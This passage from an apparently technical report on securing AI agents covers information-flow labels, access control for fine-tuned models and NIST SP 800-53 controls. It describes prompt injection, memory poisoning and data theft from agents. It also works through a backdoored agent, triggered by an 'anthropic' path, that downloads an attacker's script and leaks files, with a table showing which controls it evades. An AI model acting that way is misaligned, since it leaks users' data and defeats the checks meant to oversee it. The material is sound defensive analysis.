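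Separate entries also make a poisoned memory easier to clean up. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, counts a repair as successful only if it removes or neutralises the poison and preserves the harmless memories the agent needs. If the entries carry labels showing their source, a program can delete everything that came from a hostile email, including notes the agent later derived from it. Otherwise, someone has to read the notes and guess which ones to delete.

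### A model is as trustworthy as its training data

Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, a model is only as trustworthy as the least trusted document in its training data:

label(model) = label(document 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(document *n*).

A model pretrained on the open web is therefore untrusted before it has read a single email. The agent designs described earlier leave this out. FIDES labels a response from its context alone, but under Biba's rule the label should be

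label(response) = label(context) ⊔ label(model).

With the extra term, every response would be untrusted, and the rule for consequential actions would block every payment. Leaving the term out amounts to endorsing the model. Developers can cite their evaluations to justify this, but the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built would have passed the same evaluations.

Suppose one of those agents runs under FIDES, and a developer asks it to tidy some logs in a directory whose path contains "anthropic". No outsider has written anything the agent has read in this session, so the context counts as trusted. The table shows what the controls in earlier sections would do when the agent tries to download and run the attacker's script, or later tries to send out private files.

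| Control | Effect on the poisoned agent |
|---|---|
| Actions only from a trusted context | None, because the context is trusted |
| Dongol's fence | None, because the agent reads nothing untrusted |
| Check that all recipients may read the data | Stops the leak, unless a trusted context is exempt |
| Sandbox with a network allowlist | Refuses the download, unless the script is on a permitted host |
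| Approval of each command | Depends on whether the user reads it |

Only controls that don't depend on why the agent acts still work. The exemption in the third row matters in practice because Microsoft's example policy for Teams has one. Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, through sandboxes, minimal permissions, allowlists and human confirmation, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. Treating the model as untrusted means that at least one control should hold even if the model is working for an attacker. It doesn't require refusing everything the model produces.

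### Who may use a fine-tuned model

Training also combines confidentiality labels. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on all its internal files, including pay policies that only the personnel department may read. Bob works in another department and has access to the model. He can ask it about the policies, and it may reveal them even if it hasn't memorised any sentence word for word.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a rule that applies FIDES's reader sets to training. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document in its fine-tuning data:

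users(model) = readers(document 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(document *n*).

They reject filters on the model's output because these can't detect whether an answer comes from a document the user isn't allowed to see. They also reject differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much a model reveals about any single record. A confidential plan may be spread over hundreds of related documents, and hiding all of them would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

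A model trained on every file in a company might have no permitted users at all. The company therefore has to choose a set of documents and a set of people such that everyone in one may read everything in the other. Mathematicians call this a biclique. Finding the largest one is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct access list in the company as a starting group of people.
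2. Collect all the documents that everyone in the group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard results with too few people or documents, and choose the one with the largest product of people and documents.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cem and Dina may all read the staff handbook. Ana, Ben and Cem may also read a product plan and some design notes. Ana and Ben may read a budget, and only Ana may read the salaries.

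| Starting group | Documents they all may read | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cem, Dina | Handbook | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Cem | Handbook, plan, notes | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Ana, Ben | Handbook, plan, notes, budget | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Ana | All five | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The method trains the model on three documents and gives Ana, Ben and Cem access to it. Dina can't use the model, and its training data doesn't include the budget. An administrator who cares more about the budget can specify the users or weight the documents differently, but every choice excludes either some users or some documents.

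Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, report that their first version is part of Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. Microsoft offered it to a limited group of early customers and planned wider access for April 2026. Microsoft advertises that only the people and departments a customer specifies can use a tuned model. With that restriction alone, a customer could specify someone who isn't cleared for all the documents, so the check against the access lists is the important part. The paper has no measurements of how useful the resulting models are.

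Another approach supports several sets of access rights in one model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents LOCKET, which trains separate LoRA adapters and uses a secret key in the prompt to select one. In tests on emails, court cases and reviews, prompts without a valid key revealed much less personal information. But LOCKET controls only which adapter is used, so everyone who holds a key would still need clearance for every document used to train that key's adapter.

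The rule also has to cover the people who receive the output. If Ana uses the model to draft a reply to a customer, the customer isn't cleared for the product plan, so Bhatt and colleagues would have the program switch to a general model without the company's data. The paper leaves changes to access lists for later work. If Cem loses access to the design notes, the company has to take the model away from him or train a new one without the notes.

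## NIST SP 800-53 and other control catalogues

Companies and government agencies usually choose their security measures from a control catalogue, a published list that auditors later check them against, so the catalogue affects what engineers build. A team that has to show an auditor a network allowlist will build one, but it may put off label tracking until auditors expect that too.

The main US catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes security standards for federal computer systems. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of the catalogue's controls, and companies can use it voluntarily.

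### Controls, enhancements, baselines and overlays

A control is a safeguard with a short identifier. For example, AC-3, the third control in the Access Control family, requires an organisation to enforce its approved permissions. NIST keeps the controls largely technology-neutral, so AC-3 can apply to a payroll database or an AI agent.

Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-4, for example, an organisation must control where information flows, based on `[Assignment: organization-defined information flow control policies]`. The organisation writes these policies itself, and the auditor checks whether it follows them.

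An enhancement adds a requirement to a control and has its own number in brackets. SPARTA, a reference on spacecraft security, gives the text of one, *AC-4(1)*. The enhancement requires the organisation to base its flow decisions on labels (NIST calls them "attributes") attached to the information, its source and its destination.

A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls. In the companion volume SP 800-53B, NIST provides three of them, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, then takes the highest rating:

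impact(system) = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

Suppose an agent sorts public bug reports and posts replies in the project's name. Its data is public, so confidentiality might rate low. But a malicious reply could mislead thousands of users, so integrity might rate moderate, and the system would then need the moderate baseline.

Organisations tailor the baseline by filling in the blanks in its controls, adding controls, or replacing a control with another that gives comparable protection. They may also remove controls, but they must record the reason and get an official's approval.

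An overlay is a reusable set of such adjustments for one technology, industry or kind of system. It can add, change or remove controls and fill in their blanks, and any interested group may write one (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*).

### The controls for flows and boundaries

Twelve controls and enhancements cover most of the methods in this report.

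| Identifier | What the organisation must do | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3 | Enforce approved permissions | Yes |
| AC-3(3) | Enforce mandatory access control | No |
| AC-4 | Enforce a policy on where information may flow | Yes |
| AC-4(1) | Base those decisions on labels | No |
| AC-16 | Attach labels to information and keep them attached | No |
| AC-25 | Use a reference monitor | No |
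| SC-7 | Monitor and control traffic at the system's boundaries | Yes |
| SC-7(5) | Refuse network traffic by default | Yes |
| SC-7(8) | Route chosen traffic through authenticated proxies | Yes |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent data theft, and test for it | No |
| SC-16 | Send labels along with data exchanged between systems | No |
| SI-10 | Check that chosen inputs are valid | Yes |

AC-4 is the catalogue's version of information-flow control. The examples in Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement* are mostly about networks, such as blocking outside traffic that claims to come from inside the organisation. The enhancements, numbered up to 32, go further. According to CSC-ESA, AC-4(2) can be met with domain and type enforcement, which SELinux uses.

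AC-16 covers labels within a system, and SC-16 covers labels on data that passes between systems or their components. Microsoft's labels in MCP messages would be a way to meet SC-16. AC-25 repeats Anderson's 1972 definition of a reference monitor almost unchanged.

SI-10 is the weakest fit for agents. It works well for a date field, where a program can check the length, the characters and the range. A bug report is free text, so a hidden instruction is as valid as any other text in it. The enhancement SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources or approved formats. It resembles the trust floor in GitHub's gateway and has the same drawback for triage.

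### Mandatory access control in AC-3(3)

AC-3(3) is the strictest control in the table. NIST applies it to "subjects", meaning users and the processes that act for them, so an agent counts as one. Once a subject has access to some information, the policy must prevent it from:

- passing the information to anyone unauthorised
- granting its own privileges to others
- changing the labels the policy relies on
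- choosing the labels on anything it creates or modifies
- changing the access rules.

NIST gives the Bell–LaPadula and Biba policies as examples. The ban on changing the rules would disallow a coding agent that can edit its own sandbox settings. The ban on choosing labels means a model can't label its own summary of a stranger's email as trustworthy.

An organisation can exempt named subjects from any of these bans, which is how the catalogue allows declassification and endorsement. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, a maintainer whose thumbs-up raises a comment's trust level would be an exempt subject. NIST wants these subjects to have only the privileges they need.

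The AC-3(3) policy also applies only inside the system, and NIST warns that information may need other protection once it leaves. Most agents send their whole context to a model provider at every step. A company that uses AC-3(3) therefore has to decide whether the provider is inside the system and, if it isn't, what protects the data there.

### What the moderate baseline leaves out

The moderate baseline includes most of the boundary controls in the table but none of those that require labels or a reference monitor. The high baseline also omits them, although myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* counts 370 controls and enhancements in it. An organisation using either baseline must enforce some flow policy under AC-4 but can do so with network addresses alone.

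NIST designed its control baselines for general-purpose systems on a network. It left out communication between systems in different security domains (roughly, areas with different security policies), insider threats, and advanced attackers who stay in a network for a long time. Where one of these cases applies, NIST says the organisation probably needs more controls.

An agent that reads both private source code and issues filed by strangers arguably connects two security domains. An auditor could use that to justify asking for AC-4(1) and AC-16 now, without waiting for guidance on AI. The organisation could reply that it owns both repositories and that they fall under one policy, and SP 800-53B doesn't settle the point.

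### NIST's planned overlays for AI

NIST proposed a series of AI overlays in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. It planned five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an office assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which produces scores or forecasts
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

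The planned method starts with a use case and an assessment of which of its risks are specific to AI. NIST then selects and tailors controls for those risks, and an organisation compares these controls with the ones it already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides list indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources among the risks for generative AI.

The most developed text is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop on 14 January. The volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, comes last in NIST's publication plan and covers both agent use cases. NIST intended to release drafts of the general overview and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. It planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.

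In October, the January outline was still the only download on the project page. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists the two agent use cases but no draft or final overlay for either.

The October update mainly renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS. A presidential order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new abbreviation is ambiguous in SP 800-53, where SI already stands for the System and Information Integrity family. SI-10, for example, is the control for input validation.

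### The controls in the January outline

The outline works through eleven controls and enhancements as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning and automated monitoring. The other six go beyond it:

- threat modelling by developers
- quality metrics for development
- reuse of information about known threats
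- detection of denial-of-service attacks
- prevention of data theft, SC-7(10)
- detection of unauthorised commands, SI-3(8).

NIST leaves the requirements of all eleven controls unchanged. It adds guidance to each and suggests a value for one blank, the frequency of vulnerability scans.

Some of this guidance would also apply to agents. In its guidance on least privilege, NIST includes AI agents among the "non-human identities" that should have only the access they need. It also suggests that services shouldn't share identities.

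The guidance on SC-7(10) concerns someone who queries a model to extract its training data or learn how it works. That is a different problem from the attacks in this report. In EchoLeak and GitLost, the stolen data came from files and emails rather than the model's training data.

For SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as programs detect SQL injection. This is reasonable for a system that turns sensor readings into a forecast, but it would be poor advice for an agent, because an injected instruction can look like ordinary business writing.

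NIST lists another 48 controls as candidates, including AC-3 and SI-10. The candidate closest to the labels in FIDES is PT-3(1), which involves tagging personal data with the purposes for which an organisation may use it. AC-4, AC-16, AC-25 and SC-16 are on neither list, but NIST describes the lists as incomplete, so it may add them later.

The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so AC-4 and default refusal should be in place even though the outline doesn't select them. But the baseline includes no label controls, so an organisation that followed both documents exactly would still have no labels. This gap matters little for predictive AI, where the output is often a single score, but it would matter a great deal if NIST made the same assumption for agents. In the outline, NIST invites suggestions for other ways to choose which controls to assume,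 and it says it will revisit the assumption.

### AC-4 and SC-7 for an issue-triage agent

With no agent overlay available, a company has to write its own statements. Suppose it runs a triage agent on a public repository, in an arrangement like GitHub's, with a firewall, an MCP gateway and a separate job that publishes the agent's output. The company also has private repositories. It could fill in the blank in AC-4 with these rules:

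1. The gateway labels every item with its repository and its author's trust level.
2. The context has the join of the labels on everything in it, including the issue that started the run.
3. The agent may only add a label from a fixed list and post one comment, both on that issue.
4. The publishing job refuses a public comment if the context includes private data.
5. A maintainer may release a refused comment after reading its exact text.

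Rule 4 is the flow check. If *S* is the set of private repositories that contributed to the context, the job publishes the comment automatically only if

*S*(context) = ∅.

Rule 3 limits what a stranger's text can cause, but it doesn't stop the agent from posting bad advice. A team worried about that could require approval for comments as well, but this would mean many more prompts.

For SC-7, the statements could read as follows, with the company's choices in bold.

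| Control | Statement |
|---|---|
| SC-7(5) | Refuse traffic by default **at the container's firewall**, with exceptions for **the model provider and the MCP gateway** |
| SC-7(8) | Route **all web traffic from the agent's container** to **the internet** through an authenticated proxy |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent the theft of private data, and test this **every month and after each change to the workflow or the model** |

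### Evidence for an auditor

NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, has auditors examine records, interview staff and run tests. For the triage agent, they might request this evidence:

| Requirement | Records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Labelling rules and gateway logs | File an issue from a new account and find its label in the log |
| No private data in public comments | The setting that switches on enforcement | Plant a marker in a dummy private repository and try to publish it |
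| Approval of exact text | Each approved comment and its approver | Change one word after approval |
| Refusal by default | An owner and a reason for every permitted domain | Contact an unlisted domain from inside the container |
| Use of the proxy | The rules that redirect traffic | Run a program that ignores the proxy settings |
| Regular theft tests | Dated results and any repairs | Repeat one through a permitted channel, such as a comment |

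The setting in the second row is worth checking because, in June 2026, GitHub's system tracked secrecy labels without enforcing them. An auditor couldn't have learned this from a log, even if every label in it was correct. An auditor could also ask maintainers in interviews what they think a thumbs-up does.

For the marker test, the tester should replace the model with a short script that always tries to publish the marker. A well-trained model might refuse, and the test would then pass even if the publishing job had no working check. Zhou and colleagues simulated successful injections in their tests of ELBA for a similar reason.

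The amount of testing depends on the kind of control. A fixed rule needs roughly one test for each way it can decide. A filter that relies on a model needs many more, because its answers vary with the wording. If such a filter stops 30 attacks out of 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

at the usual 95% confidence level.

A much weaker policy could also pass the audit. The company could fill the blank in AC-4 with "the firewall's domain allowlist" and show that the firewall enforces it. Like GitHub's own firewall, the allowlist wouldn't stop an attack such as GitLost. An auditor who thinks the policy is too weak can challenge it, but AC-4 doesn't require a particular policy.

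### How a label passes through a model

AC-16 requires an organisation to keep labels attached to information in storage, processing and transmission. This requirement is clear when a program copies a file, but when a model reads fifty labelled messages and writes a new one, the organisation has to decide which label the new message gets. FIDES uses the join of all fifty labels, while RTBAS uses the join of the labels on the messages its screener marks as relevant. SP 800-53 doesn't prescribe either method.

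AC-3(3) narrows the choice a little because it bars subjects from choosing the labels on objects they create. RTBAS comes close to allowing this, since its screener's selection determines the label on the agent's next call. A strict auditor might accept this only if the organisation listed the screener as an exempt subject and could justify trusting it.

The catalogue also leaves open whether a flow includes influence or only copied data. FIDES counts only copied data, while LLMbda also counts influence. A company could adopt either definition and should record which one it uses.

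G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces AC-4(3), which covers information-flow rules that change with conditions. NIST's examples of such conditions are changes in risk tolerance and detected threats. They don't include a context that becomes less trustworthy in the normal course of work, so an agent that loses its tools after reading a stranger's text may not meet the control.

Neither AC-4 nor AC-16 sets a label for the model itself, so an agent trained on poisoned data could pass the same checks as a clean one. Supply-chain controls such as SR-4 (provenance) cover that risk separately. The catalogue also has no measure of how many legitimate tasks a policy blocks, and these blocked tasks were the main drawback in the tests of FIDES and ELBA.

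### ISO, Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP and CIS

Other catalogues divide the subject differently.

| Publication | Contents | Closest to labels | Closest to a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002:2022 | 93 controls | Classifying and labelling information | Data leakage prevention, network segregation, web filtering |
| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives | Data classification and records of data flows | Network security and segmentation |
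| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten risks | Memory and context poisoning | Tool misuse |

ISO/IEC 27002 is an international standard that explains how to implement controls. Companies are certified under its companion, ISO/IEC 27001, and choose controls from their own risk assessment instead of a low, moderate or high baseline. The labelling control in ISO/IEC 27002 mostly covers how staff mark and handle information. A company could extend it to messages inside an agent, but an auditor wouldn't necessarily expect that.

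The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is more useful for deciding who must do what, because it divides responsibility among parties such as the cloud company, the model provider and the customer. This division matters in cases like EchoLeak, where the customer controlled only part of the route.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of web security risks, published its list for AI agents in December 2025. The first entry is goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection. Each entry suggests defences, but the list mainly describes risks, so it works best as a check on controls chosen elsewhere. For example, a team that had written only SC-7 statements would notice that it had no defence against memory poisoning.

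The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which maintains another widely used set of controls, has published companion guides for language models, agents and MCP. The press release *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, published by Zawya, says that AI brings risks that traditional controls "were never built to address" and that companies can use the guides without adopting a new framework. CIS wrote the guides with two security companies that work in this market and stand to benefit from both claims.

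### Whether existing controls are enough

Pillitteri and Vassilev argue that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any other software. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, auditors have procedures for checking it, and its controls contain blanks that organisations can fill in to suit new kinds of system. NIST (2025) likewise says that organisations "don't have to start from scratch".

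Recent US government advice supports this view for boundary protection. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them least privilege, single-use infrastructure and strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway. Except for single-use infrastructure, these practices are close to AC-6, SC-7(5) and SC-7(8). The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, which is a stronger assumption than most companies make about their office software.

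People who argue for new controls point to what agents do differently, and NIST makes part of that argument too. Its August 2025 concept paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, says that AI systems "introduce different security challenges and risks than traditional software". In the January outline, NIST asked reviewers whether it should add controls that aren't in SP 800-53.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they include keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and recording its actions in a log that it can't alter. To stop a confused-deputy attack, an organisation has to combine several of the principles, including least privilege and access decisions made by fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards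 and technology don't fully meet every principle.

The existing controls seem adequate for networks, credentials and sandboxes, where an agent resembles any other unreliable program. They are less adequate for a model's output, because an organisation can comply with AC-4 and AC-16 without a sound rule for labelling it. Closing that gap may not require a new control, because an overlay can set parameters that existing controls leave open. NIST could specify in the agent volume that a model's output gets the join of the labels in its context, and that any exception needs approval from outside the model.
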